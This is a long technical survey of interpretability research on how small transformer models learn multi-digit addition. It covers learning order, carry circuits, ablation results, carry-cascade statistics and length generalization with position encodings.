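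Number the columns from 0 at the units. Let *a*ₖ be the first number's digit in column *k*, *s*ₖ the answer digit there, and *c*ₖ₊₁ the carry into the next column up. For four random numbers below 1,000, Zhao and colleagues proved that

- *I*(*a*₂; *s*₃) > 0
- *I*(*a*ᵢ; *s*ⱼ) = 0 for every input column *i* and for *j* = 0, 1 and 2
- *I*(*a*ₖ; *s*ₖ | *c*ₖ₊₁) > 0 for *k* = 0, 1 and 2

A hundreds digit by itself helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. A single input digit doesn't help to predict any lower answer digit until the carry out of its column is known.

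Adding two one-digit numbers shows why. Suppose the first number is 7 and the second is equally likely to be any digit. The last digit of the sum is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so knowing the 7 doesn't help us predict it. If we also know there is no carry, the second number must be 0, 1 or 2, and the last digit must be 7, 8 or 9. If there is a carry, the last digit must be between 0 and 6. Averaged over all pairs of digits, when the carry is known, the first digit provides about 0.42 of the 3.32 bits needed to determine a random digit.

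Zhao and colleagues use this to explain the learning order. The model first learns the only signal visible from the start, the link between the hundreds digits and the thousands digit of the answer. To predict the thousands digit well, it has to represent the carry out of the hundreds column. This makes the signal for the hundreds digit visible, and the process repeats down to the units. The model can't read the carries out of the tens and units columns from the written answer, because the next higher answer digit mixes each carry with that column's own random sum, which hides it completely.

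The theorem doesn't prove this explanation, because it covers only one input digit at a time. The four units digits together determine the units digit of the answer, without any carry. Knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it, so a partial solution doesn't reduce the model's loss. That is a good reason for the model to learn the units digit late, but it doesn't mean the model has to learn the higher carries first.

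Zhao and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions during training. It rose to the level in the data just when the loss dropped. This has to happen whenever a model learns a digit, because correct predictions have the same statistics as the correct answers. The match is therefore consistent with most other explanations as well as theirs.

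### Does the top digit open the way for the rest?

A better test is to prevent the model from learning the higher digits. Zhao and colleagues did this either by replacing one answer digit with a random one in all the training data, or by keeping the correct digit but setting its loss to zero, so that the model was not trained to predict it.

| Format | Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|---|
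| Reversed | Thousands digit random | No lower digit learned |
| Reversed | Hundreds digit random | Tens error stays above 20%; units not learned |
| Reversed | Tens digit random | Units, hundreds and thousands learned |
| Reversed | Units digit random | All higher digits learned |
| Reversed | Thousands loss set to zero | Error on every lower digit stays near 90%, the level of guessing |
| Reversed | Hundreds loss set to zero | Tens and units errors stay near 90%; thousands improve but stay unreliable |
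| Plain | Thousands digit random | No lower digit learned |
| Plain | Hundreds digit random | Tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |

The reversed format gives a cleaner test because the model writes the thousands digit last, so a random value there can't interfere while the model is writing the lower digits. Any effect must come through the weights. Random digits could still do harm by adding unpredictable noise to training, but setting the loss on the thousands digit to zero removes that noise, and the model still failed to learn the lower digits over 800,000 steps. In this setup, training on the thousands digit evidently builds something the model needs to learn the lower digits.

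It's less clear that the model must learn each digit before the one below it. When the tens digit was random, the model still learned the units. In the plain format, it also learned the tens and units without training on the hundreds digit, but the tens took about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000 and the units about 200,000 instead of 40,000. A higher digit can also depend on a lower one, since the thousands digit stayed unreliable without training on the hundreds digit. It looks more like learning one digit helps the model learn the others, through shared parts of the network, than like a strict sequence from top to bottom.

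The tests do not show that the carry is what the model was missing, either. The thousands digit also gives the model a rough idea of the size of the sum, and perhaps any training target that made it combine the four numbers would be enough. One could check by setting the loss on the thousands digit to zero and training the model to predict the carry into that column separately. Zhao and colleagues treated the network as a black box, so they could not check whether it computed the carry internally.

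### Jumps that come from the metric

Some sudden improvements are only a matter of how one counts. If the digits of an answer are right or wrong independently of one another, the exact-match rate is the product of the digit accuracies:

exact match = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a model predicts each digit of an eight-digit answer with 50% accuracy, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 0.4% of the time. This exact-match rate rises to about 19% at 81% digit accuracy, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. A model whose digit accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 99% will therefore appear to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn the task. The jump looks sharper for longer answers.

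Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about large language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that many of these reports used exact match or a similar all-or-nothing score. They re-examined GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models sometimes answered correctly, but too rarely for a small test set to detect.

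Their argument is about models of different sizes, but multiplying the accuracies of the individual digits also estimates how often one model gets the whole answer right at different times during training. This formula is only a first approximation because digit errors are often related. One multiplication model with eight-digit answers got about 81% of its digits right but only about 1% of its answers, far below the 19% that the formula gives.

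Differences in difficulty between digits would lower the product of their accuracies, but not enough to explain this result. With an average accuracy of 81% and no digit worse than guessing, the product is lowest when six digits are at 100%, one is at 38% and one is at 10%. Independent errors would then still leave 3.8% of answers correct, so the errors were not independent.

When errors cluster, as they do when one lost carry spoils several digits, more answers have no errors, and exact match is higher than the product of the digit accuracies. Here exact match was lower than that product, since the model made about 1.5 errors per answer on average and almost every answer had at least one. Digit accuracy of 81% is misleading for such a model because it suggests the model is close to success, when it could hardly ever complete a multiplication correctly, as its exact match reflects.

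### Jumps that remain

Multiplying accuracies across digits can't explain the steep drops in the single-digit loss curves, because each curve measures only one digit. Cross-entropy also falls with every small increase in the probability of the right digit, so when the loss on the hundreds digit stays flat and then drops sharply, the model's predictions have changed quickly.

Even so, the network may have started changing internally much earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers can find continuous measures of progress behind apparently sudden abilities by working out the mechanism. Their example is modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number.

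The 2022 post had already described such a measure. Nanda and Lieberum trained a model to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs and only later learned a general method. To see how far the general method had developed, they removed its contribution from the model's output and measured how much worse the model did on its training examples. The drop in performance grew smoothly over training, starting well before the model could answer pairs it had not seen.

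But when Nanda and Lieberum instead removed the memorized part, leaving only the general method, the loss still fell steeply over a few thousand passes through the data. The general method had been growing for some time and then improved much faster. The toy calculation with two parts gives the same pattern. In one-layer models of ordinary addition, the attention pattern can also change suddenly during training.

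The way numbers are split into tokens affects both kinds of jump. If every number up to 999 is a single token, a three-digit answer is one prediction, so exact match equals token accuracy instead of being a product of several token accuracies. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models from scratch on addition with such tokens. When the answer took several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and it developed a circular representation of numbers. Single-token answers allowed several strategies, and the representation depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A learning curve from one training setup may therefore be a poor guide to how another model will learn the same sums.

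## The first addition circuits: one-layer and two-layer models, 2023–2024

A learning curve shows when a model learns a digit, but not how the trained network computes it. To find that out, Quirke and Barez examined the internals of their one-layer model in 2023, and Kruthoff did the same for two-layer models in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (January 2024).

### Three heads on a staircase

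Quirke and Barez's model adds five-digit numbers in the plain format, using three attention heads and an MLP. Just before the model produces each answer digit, each head attends mainly to two digits in the same column, one from each number. The three heads cover three neighbouring columns, and they all move one column to the right for the next answer digit.

A plot of these weights, with one row per text position, shows two descending staircases, one across each number's digits. Each step is three digits wide because the model has three heads. Models trained on 10-digit and 15-digit sums had the same pattern.

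For the hundreds digit of the answer, the heads supply three pieces of information:

- the last digit of the sum in the hundreds column (ten possible values)
- whether the tens column sums to 8 or less, to exactly 9, or to 10 or more (three values)
- whether the units column sums to 10 or more (two values)

In general, let *t*ₖ be the sum of the two question digits in column *k*, *c*ₖ the carry-in and *s*ₖ the answer digit. The circuit computes

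*s*ₖ = (*t*ₖ + *c*ₖ) mod 10

*c*ₖ = 1 if *t*ₖ₋₁ ≥ 10, or if *t*ₖ₋₁ = 9 and *t*ₖ₋₂ ≥ 10; otherwise *c*ₖ = 0

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. The carry-in therefore depends on two columns:

| Column below | Next column down sums to 9 or less | Next column down sums to 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sums to 8 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Sums to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums to 10 or more | 1 | 1 |

These six combinations and the ten possible values for the digit's own column make 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 cases. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorized the right answer digit for each case, but they do not prove it. The MLP could instead compute the carry first and then add it, which would leave only 20 cases (ten digits, each with or without a carry). Both methods give the same answers, so telling them apart would require examining the MLP's internal computation.

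The digits at the ends of the answer need fewer inputs. The highest digit, for example, is just the carry, because its column has no question digits.

### Removing positions and heads

Quirke and Barez first switched off the layer's calculations at one position at a time and measured the loss.

| Position switched off | Digit predicted there | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 11 before the equals sign | None | 0.070 |
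| Equals sign | Highest | 0.322 |
| First answer digit | Ten-thousands | 0.497 |
| Second answer digit | Thousands | 0.604 |
| Third answer digit | Hundreds | 0.921 |
| Fourth answer digit | Tens | 1.181 |
| Fifth answer digit | Units | 1.021 |
| Sixth answer digit | None | 0.070 |

The loss rises only at the six positions where the model predicts an answer digit, but this result was almost inevitable with a one-layer model.

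Removing one head at a time is a better test. On questions that need no carry, the loss was 4.712 without head 1 (the heads are numbered from 0), but only 0.016 without head 0 and 0.062 without head 2. Head 1 therefore supplies the information from the answer digit's own column. A loss of 4.7 is about twice the loss from guessing and corresponds to a probability of less than 1% for the right digit, so the damaged model was confident in wrong answers.

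To test whether another model would learn the same circuit, Quirke and Barez trained one with a different random seed and optimizer, and required it to write a plus sign before the answer. In this model, removing head 1 affected all six answer digits, removing head 0 affected all but the units digit, and removing head 2 affected all but the tens and units digits.

This is what one would expect if head 1 reads the digit's own column, head 0 the next lower column and head 2 the one below that. The tens digit has only one lower column and the units digit has none, so three of the 18 combinations of head and digit have no column to read. When Quirke and colleagues later reproduced the one-layer model, they also counted 15 useful combinations. In the second model of 2023, however, an automated search could not identify the purpose of every part.

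The model also learned to add with two heads, but a single head then read several columns, which made its role harder to interpret. With four heads, two had identical staircases, and removing either raised the loss, so they probably shared one task. Quirke and Barez chose three heads because the roles were then easiest to separate, so the neat match between heads and columns is partly a result of that choice.

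### Where the window runs out

The circuit correctly computes 145 + 155 = 300, which has one column that sums to nine. For the hundreds digit, the heads supply a sum of 2 from the hundreds column (1 + 1), a sum of 9 from the tens and a sum of at least 10 from the units. The circuit adds a carry to the 2 and writes 3. For the tens digit, it adds a carry to the 9 and writes 0. The units digit is also 0.

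In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry has to pass through two sum-to-nine columns:

| Answer digit | Own column | Column below | Next column down | Circuit writes | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | Less than 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 or more | None | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 0 | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The circuit gets the thousands digit wrong because its window at that point covers only the thousands, hundreds and tens, and the carry starts in the units. The tens column sums to 9, which counts as "less than 10", so the circuit computes no carry and outputs 0. At the next digit, the window includes the units and the circuit gets the hundreds right, but it has already output the wrong thousands digit, so the result is 0000.

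Quirke and colleagues later described the error differently. In their example, the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 = 1001 with 0901, while the circuit described above would give 0001. A model would write 0901 if it carried only from columns whose own digits sum to 10 or more. It would then fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums, while a model with a three-column window would fail on only about 1%. The reproduced one-layer model failed on 12,621 of a million test sums, or 1.3%, which fits the three-column window much better.

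Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to lower the loss without adding a layer. Including more carry cascades in the training data sped up training but did not reduce the final loss. Using four or five attention heads did not help. Neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the model more positions to work in before its first answer digit. The extra positions were unlikely to help because a single layer cannot use them. The smallest network with a much lower loss had two layers with three heads each.

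An ideal attention head would skip the columns that sum to 9 and attend to the nearest column that settles the carry. A head in the first layer can't do this because its attention weights depend on digits that haven't been added yet. Each key contains only one digit, and a 4 alone doesn't determine whether its column sums to 9.

One layer could still handle long cascades. A head could attend to several columns and give each a tenth of the weight of the column to its left. For 445 + 555, the weighted total of the column sums is 9 + 0.9 + 0.10 = 10, so there is a carry into the thousands. For 444 + 555, it is 9.99, so there is no carry. The MLP would have to distinguish 9.99 from 10, and each further column would require ten times the precision.

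Results from another group suggest that some one-layer models use information from more than three columns. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on five-digit addition in the plain format and tested them on 10,000 new random sums. Accuracy was 89.1% with one head, 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three and 100% with four or more.

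Qiu and colleagues found the same kind of staircase and also attributed the model's trouble with cascades to the three-column window. However, a model limited to three columns could get only about 99% of such sums right, so the models with three or more heads must have used information from further away. Qiu and colleagues inferred the window from a picture of the attention weights, where a small weight on a distant column is easy to miss. They removed heads only from their multiplication models, so they did not test this explanation for addition.

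### A second layer

Kruthoff's main model is an encoder, which reads the whole question in both directions. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and its vectors have 128 entries. The model adds two three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000. Three equals signs follow the question, and the model predicts one answer digit at each of them, all at once. Kruthoff trained six copies, starting from different random weights, on 30% of the 500,500 possible questions, and all six learned to add perfectly.

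In the first layer, each digit attends to the digit in the same column of the other number. The attention head copies information about that second digit, and the residual stream adds this to the information already there about the first. When Kruthoff removed what the residual stream carried past the attention step, average accuracy fell to 13%. Pairs with the same sum, such as 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, still give different combined vectors, which later parts of the network have to treat alike.

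Kruthoff then applied PCA to the internal states for 20,000 sums. After the first layer's attention, the main direction separated states whose column summed to 10 or more from the rest. After the MLP, these groups were tighter, and in the tens and units columns a second direction separated sums of exactly 9. The first layer therefore distinguishes the three cases that determine a carry, which are sums of 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more.

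In the second layer, attention brings these results to the equals signs. One head reads each answer digit's own column, and the other mostly reads the columns below it. After attention, PCA separated the answer digits that need a carry from those that don't. After the last MLP, the states were grouped by answer digit instead, so a 3 that included a carry was close to a 3 that did not. This suggests that attention determines where carries are needed and the MLP adds them.

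### Wrong by exactly one

To test this, Kruthoff divided the sums into five classes by where carries occur. He then measured accuracy for each class and digit after setting to zero the output of either the last MLP or the more important second-layer head, which he calls the decision head. The table gives the percentage of correct hundreds, tens and units digits, averaged over the six models. Digits that should receive a carry are in bold.

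| Class of sums | Example | Without the decision head | Without the last MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No column reaches 10 | 123 + 456 = 579 | 52, 31, 100 | 90, 95, 96 |
| Only the tens reach 10 | 152 + 263 = 415 | **100**, 49, 100 | **14**, 99, 96 |
| The units reach 10; the tens sum to 8 or less | 126 + 237 = 363 | 58, **100**, 100 | 89, **10**, 99 |
| Both the tens and the units reach 10 | 156 + 267 = 423 | **100**, **100**, 100 | **14**, **1**, 99 |
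| The units reach 10; the tens sum to 9 | 145 + 155 = 300 | **100**, **100**, 100 | **12**, **0**, 99 |

Without the last MLP, the model got at least 89% of the digits right where no carry was needed, but at most 14% where one was. Without the decision head, it was right on every digit that needed a carry, but was often wrong on digits that didn't need one.

Low accuracy could mean that the damaged model had failed to carry or that the damage had scrambled the digits in some other way. To find out which, Kruthoff adjusted the damaged model's output up or down by 1 and compared it with the right answer again. This fixed every error, to within rounding, so the missing operation is the addition of a carry. For example, without the last MLP, 12% of the hundreds digits in the last class were right and the other 88% were exactly one too low. If the damaged model had picked wrong digits at random,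 only about one in nine of them would have been off by one in the expected direction.

The decision head's role is less clear. Kruthoff suggests that the model needs this head to determine where a carry belongs, and that its predictions become uncertain without it. PCA supports this, since removing the head mixed up states that need a carry with states that don't, while removing the other head left them separate. But where the damaged models' predictions were uncertain, accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so an average of 52% does not mean that each model was right about half the time.

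Setting the head's output to zero may also have caused the extra carries. Zero is not a neutral value, and if the last MLP responds to it as it would to a weak carry signal, the model will add carries where none belong. Quirke and Barez avoided this problem by replacing a head's output with its average.

Kruthoff also measured how much the last MLP reduces the spread among the states of sums with the same answer digit. The spread shrank to 42% of its earlier value for the hundreds digit, 13% for the tens and 28% for the units. Kruthoff takes this as further evidence that the MLP adds carries, but it adds little support, because the last layer has to group states by answer whether or not it adds carries. The states for the units digit, which never receives a carry, also moved closer together.

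Removing only the neurons (single units of the MLP) that were more active when a carry was needed gave a better result. In one model, these were about 86 of the 128 neurons. Without them, the model left out the carry in every sum that needed one but still got the other sums right.

### One carry as a turn, and the electrical analogy

In one model, Kruthoff found that the states at the tens digit formed a pentagon, with the answer digits 0 and 5 at one corner, 1 and 6 at the next, and so on. Sums with a carry formed a second pentagon, turned by one corner relative to the first, so adding a carry is a rotation by one step. Another direction separated digits below 5 from the rest, distinguishing 1 from 6, for example.

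Kruthoff compares the network to a full adder, the electrical circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. A full adder first adds the two digits, as the network's first layer does, and then adds the carry, as the last MLP does. Removing the last MLP is like connecting the first sum directly to the output, so each column's sum lacks its carry.

The comparison works less well for carry cascades. A chain of full adders passes a carry from one column to the next, but the two-layer model computes all its digits at once. To get the hundreds digit of 145 + 155, it has to combine information about the tens and the units without first computing the tens digit.

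### How general the two-layer circuit is

The division of work was clearer in some models than in others. One model that Kruthoff trained on only 10% of the sums gathered information about the column below in the first layer instead of the second. With an MLP of 1,024 neurons, removing the whole MLP usually damaged every kind of sum, and only removing about 650 selected neurons isolated the carry. In three-layer models, removing any single head from the last two layers had little effect, probably because several heads shared the task.

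Two other experiments support the general account. In the first, Kruthoff trained a two-layer model on four-digit sums, with about 50 million possible questions. The model also reached perfect accuracy. Without its last MLP, it got every digit that needed a carry wrong by exactly one.

In the second, he trained a decoder, which reads only left to right, to write its answer one digit at a time in the plain format. Its first layer combined the two digits in each column at the second number's digit, since the first number's digits can't attend to anything later. One second-layer head again supplied the carry information, and without it the model always added a carry. Without the last MLP, most digits that needed a carry were one too low. The two-layer circuit therefore doesn't require reading in both directions or outputting all the digits at once.

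### A sudden change in attention

Kruthoff also trained encoders with a single layer, which never reached perfect accuracy. At some point in training, their loss suddenly dropped, their accuracy jumped, and their attention weights went from no clear pattern to a staircase that paired digits in the same column. The two heads could change at different times, each with its own drop in loss. The same change occurred in all six models and in six others with a smaller training set and stronger weight decay. Two-layer models formed their staircases very early.

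It makes sense for the loss to drop once attention pairs the right digits, but this does not show that the change in attention is sudden at every scale. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured what share of the attention goes to the correct positions:

attention progress = (total size of the weights at the correct positions) / (total size of all weights)

The main task Gopalani and Hu gave their models was to add neighbouring numbers in a list and give the remainder after division by 17. The attention measure rose gradually and had already grown noticeably while the loss was barely falling. When they multiplied the correct attention weights by ten from the start of training, the model learned sooner, and when they reduced these weights, it learned later. Giving a new model the attention of a trained one removed the plateau in the loss, but giving it a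 trained MLP did not.

Gopalani and Hu also saw the loss plateau and then drop suddenly when they trained a model to add numbers of up to four digits and write the answer in reverse. During the plateau, the model could already predict the highest digit, even though it wrote that digit last, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

The two findings on attention may be compatible. Each of Kruthoff's epochs (passes through the training data) contained about 147 weight updates. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, much of the early progress took place between updates 50 and 150, which would look like a jump if measured once per epoch. Gopalani and Hu also left softmax out of their main experiments. Kruthoff's models used softmax, which can turn a steady change in the attention scores into a much more abrupt shift in the attention weights.

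### Comparing the two accounts

| | Quirke and Barez | Kruthoff's main model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer, three heads, reads left to right | Two layers, two heads each, reads in both directions |
| Sums | Two five-digit numbers | Two three-digit numbers, total below 1,000 |
| Answer | One digit at a time, highest first | All three digits at once |
| Where columns are added | Just before each answer digit | At the question digits, in the first layer |
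| Where the carry is worked out | In the MLP, from three columns | In the second layer's attention |
| Where the carry is added | In the same MLP | In the last MLP |
| Most sum-to-nine columns a carry can cross | Four | One |

In both models, attention pairs the digits of each column and an MLP adds the carry. Both treat a sum of 9 as a special case, and neither works through the columns from right to left as people do.

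Kruthoff's main experiment used three-digit numbers, where no digit of the answer depends on more than three columns, so it cannot show whether the second layer overcomes the limit of the three-column window. His four-digit model is better evidence, because some of its sums carry a one across two columns whose digits add to nine, and the one-layer circuit fails on those sums.

Kruthoff describes his one-layer models as not carrying at all, because PCA never grouped their states by whether a carry was needed, but Quirke and Barez found that their one-layer model handles most carries. A model could carry without forming these groups. If its MLP goes straight from three columns to the answer digit, as in the proposed table of 60 cases, the MLP's output should be grouped by answer and need not show the carry separately. Kruthoff also plotted only the first two principal components, and his one-layer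 models had two heads rather than the three in Quirke and Barez's model.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The evidence that the last MLP in Kruthoff's model adds the carry is almost entirely from ablation, but it is unusually convincing because removing the MLP produces errors of exactly one. The roles assigned to the three heads in the one-layer model are based on ablation and attention patterns, and the model's failures on long carry cascades support them. Kruthoff's claim that the first layer sorts columns by whether they reach 10 is based on PCA alone. He did not test whether changing that information changes the answer.

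Activation patching could test this directly. In 145 + 155, one could replace the state for the units column with one from a sum whose units digits add to less than 10. If later layers use this information, the answer's tens digit should change from 0 to 9 and its hundreds digit from 3 to 2. Quirke and colleagues later ran similar tests on deeper models that can handle much longer cascades.

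## Rare carry cascades and longer numbers as tests of a learned algorithm

The one-layer circuit that fails on 445 + 555 still gets about 99% of random five-digit sums right. High accuracy on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general method. Sums with long carry cascades and sums with more digits than any in training are harder tests.

### How rare cascades are

Suppose every digit of both numbers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A column then produces a carry by itself with probability 0.45 and sums to nine with probability 0.10. For a carry to start in a given column and cross the next *k* columns, all *k* have to sum to nine, which has probability 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ. A sum of two *n*-digit numbers has *n* − *k* columns where such a cascade can start, so the expected number of them is

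(*n* − *k*) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ

For ten-digit numbers, the expected number of such cascades per sum is 8 × 0.0045 = 0.036 for *k* = 2 and 7 × 0.00045, or about 0.003, for *k* = 3. The share of sums with at least one is slightly lower because a few sums contain two, but the difference matters only for *k* = 1.

| Sum-to-nine columns the carry crosses | Share of random ten-digit sums | Expected number in a million sums |
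|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 35% | 351,000 |
| 2 or more | 3.6% | 35,700 |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 3,150 |
| 4 or more | 0.03% | 270 |
| 5 or more | 0.002% | 22 |
| 7 or more | 0.00001% | 0.14 |

A model that fails on every cascade across three or more columns still gets about 99.7% of sums right. The longest possible cascade, from the units through all nine columns above, occurs about once in two billion sums.

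By the formula, 1.35% of five-digit sums have a cascade across two or more columns, close to the one-layer model's failure rate of 1.3%. Quirke and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions involve the deepest class of cascade, close to the table's figure for four or more columns.

### What a random test can miss

A model that fails on every carry cascade across four or more columns still has a 76% chance of getting 1,000 random ten-digit sums all right. If it also fails on every cascade across three columns, the chance is 4%.

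A confidence interval makes part of this uncertainty visible. If a model makes no errors on *n* random questions, the upper end of the usual 95% interval for its error rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*) ≈ 3.7 / *n*

Quirke and colleagues tested each of their models on a million questions and published such intervals. The interval runs up to 3.7 errors per million for a model with no failures, and from 0.24 to 7.2 per million for a model with two.

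These limits apply to average performance over the distribution the test questions are drawn from. If the questions are drawn uniformly, a model that gets every sum right except those with a carry cascade across seven or more columns has an 87% chance of answering a million ten-digit sums without an error. An exact algorithm has to be right on every input, but a uniform sample contains almost none of the inputs most likely to expose a limited algorithm.

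A better test has the same number of questions for each cascade length and gives a separate accuracy for each. If a model answers all 1,000 questions at one cascade length correctly, its error rate at that length is probably below 0.37%. Quirke and Barez made a small test of this kind by writing over 100 questions by hand and grouping them by the kind of carry they needed. One was 81818 + 18182, where the carry crosses four columns whose digits sum to nine.

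The test should also include long runs of sum-to-nine columns that no carry reaches. Kruthoff's two-layer models, with one attention head removed, still got every digit right in sums like 145 + 155 but often added a carry where none had arrived. These damaged models would have scored perfectly on a test made only of completed cascades. Pairs such as 44444 + 55555 and 44445 + 55555 expose the mistake because they differ only in the units column. It also makes sense to vary where the run starts and which digits it contains, because a model might handle 4 + 5 correctly and 0 + 9 incorrectly.

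### Errors sorted by number of carries

Jelassi and colleagues sorted the errors of one of their encoders by the carries in each sum. The encoder had trained on numbers of up to five digits and got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in successive columns. More carries, or longer runs of them, made no further difference. Wrong answers usually had a few wrong digits, mostly the two leftmost.

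This pattern doesn't show that carrying causes the failures. About half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry, and over 98% of random 20-digit sums have at least three carries with two in a row, so nearly all failures would fall into this group whatever their cause. Jelassi and colleagues did compare accuracy between groups, which is the right comparison, but only about 150 of 10,000 random sums would lack two successive carries.

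Successive columns can each produce their own carry without forming a cascade, as in 55 + 66. A carry crosses two or more columns that sum to nine in about 8% of random 20-digit sums, but the encoder failed on 43%, so such cascades can explain at most a fifth of its failures.

Cascades also don't explain why the errors were in the highest digits. A cascade can start in any column, so they alone would spread errors almost evenly over all but the lowest digits. The format may have contributed, since it has no leading zeros and so the model has to determine whether the answer has 20 or 21 digits.

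### Telling the model which digits belong together

Longer numbers make it harder for a model to find the two digits in a column, and how much harder depends on how the model encodes positions.

With absolute positions, a model trained on five-digit numbers has never added a digit in the sixth place, and nothing connects that place to the others. With relative positions, a model can learn to attend a fixed number of places back, but this works only if the distance between matching digits stays the same. Jelassi and colleagues ensured this for numbers of equal length by padding every number with blanks to the full test length.

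A more direct method is to label the columns. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) put a letter, called an index hint, before each digit. For example, 653 might become a6b5c3, and the matching digits of the other number get the same letters. This doubles the length of the text, and the model has to write the letters in its answer too.

Two methods from 2024 put the same information into the position numbers instead. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number, starting at the units. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave the same position number to all digits with the same place value. For 653 + 49 = 702, the schemes look like this:

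| Scheme | Text | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 653+049=2070 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 11 12 |
| Coupled | 653+049=2070 | 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 |
| Abacus | 356+94=207 | 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |

The three units digits (3, 9 and 2) all have position 8 in the coupled scheme and position 1 in the Abacus scheme. Their absolute positions are 3, 7 and 9, and these change with the length of the question.

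Both new methods start numbering positions at a random value during training. A model with Abacus embeddings might see a 20-digit number labelled 1 to 20 in one example and 100 to 119 in another. It therefore trains on labels up to about 120, although it never sees more than 20 of them in one number. When it is tested on longer numbers, it has already seen each digit's label in training.

### How far the models got

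| Study | Position information | Longest numbers in training | Length tested | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Absolute | 5 digits | 6 digits | 3.1% at best |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Relative | 5 digits | 15 digits | 98.3% at best |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Relative | 5 digits | 20 digits | 21.3% at best |
| McLeish and colleagues | Abacus | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% |
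| Cho and colleagues | Coupled | 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 95% |
| Cho and colleagues | Coupled | 20 digits | 135 digits | Over 95% |
| Cho and colleagues | Coupled | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% |

The studies used different networks and formats, so the table is not a fair comparison of position schemes. The figures for coupled positions are medians over repeated runs of a one-layer model. Cho and colleagues also tested index hints in a six-layer model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, which failed completely from 70 digits on.

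*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports better results from combining index hints with a more flexible form of relative positions, with near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. However, McLeish and colleagues point out that the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, and that some of the study's models got nothing right at 90 digits.

Architecture also mattered. With Abacus embeddings, a standard network averaged 92.9% accuracy on lengths beyond its training, up to 100 digits. Adding the original input again at later layers and running the same layers repeatedly raised this to 99.1%. But Cho and colleagues found that coupled models with one to five layers did about equally well, and a six-layer model did slightly worse. They suspect that the deeper network learned a shortcut that works only for the trained lengths.

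An addition problem can also get longer by including more numbers. Cho and Cha (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained models to add two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. With a scratchpad, the models handled roughly two to three times as many digits and numbers as in training.

### What a fixed network can do in principle

One layer is enough for very long sums if the format helps. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with two heads and coupled positions can add numbers with up to

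2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where *d* is the length of its vectors. For *d* = 64, that is over eight million digits. The proof uses reversed answers. One head collects the two digits to be added, and the other finds the carry from the previous column's two digits and written answer digit.

Cho and colleagues found almost the same two attention patterns in a trained model, which suggests that the model learned a similar method. However, they did not report testing this by removing either head.

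*ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that turns a hand-written addition program into transformer weights. The resulting network can add numbers of any length, and it made no errors on samples with 1 to 50 digits. However, it needs *N* + 2 layers for *N*-digit numbers, so it must run its layers more times for longer numbers.

### A few long examples

Another remedy is priming, which mixes a few long examples into a training set of short ones. Jelassi and colleagues introduced it for multiplication. Without it, their models learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits by three-digit numbers but got no six-digit cases right. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit factor, a model reached almost 100% accuracy on both five-digit and 35-digit numbers. Fine-tuning on long products after training on short ones required about 1,000 examples and made the model forget how to multiply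 five-digit numbers.

The primed model still had not learned a rule that works at every length. Priming with 35-digit numbers helped only at 35 digits, and priming with even lengths helped only at even lengths. Jelassi and colleagues had to spread 500 priming examples across all lengths up to 35 to get over 95% accuracy at each one.

Kruthoff looked inside models that had failed or succeeded in this way. He trained two-layer encoders on three-digit sums, with three zeros added in front of each number so that 123 became 000123, and tested them on six-digit sums. The models got only 10–15% right. This is unsurprising, because the three highest columns had contained only zeros during training, so always writing a zero there gave the right answer.

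One model had nevertheless partly learned to add in those columns. Halfway through training, its attention paired the digits in all six columns, and it got about 20% of six-digit sums right. The training data did not reward the model for keeping this attention pattern in the unused columns, and by the end of training some of it had decayed there and accuracy had fallen to 2%.

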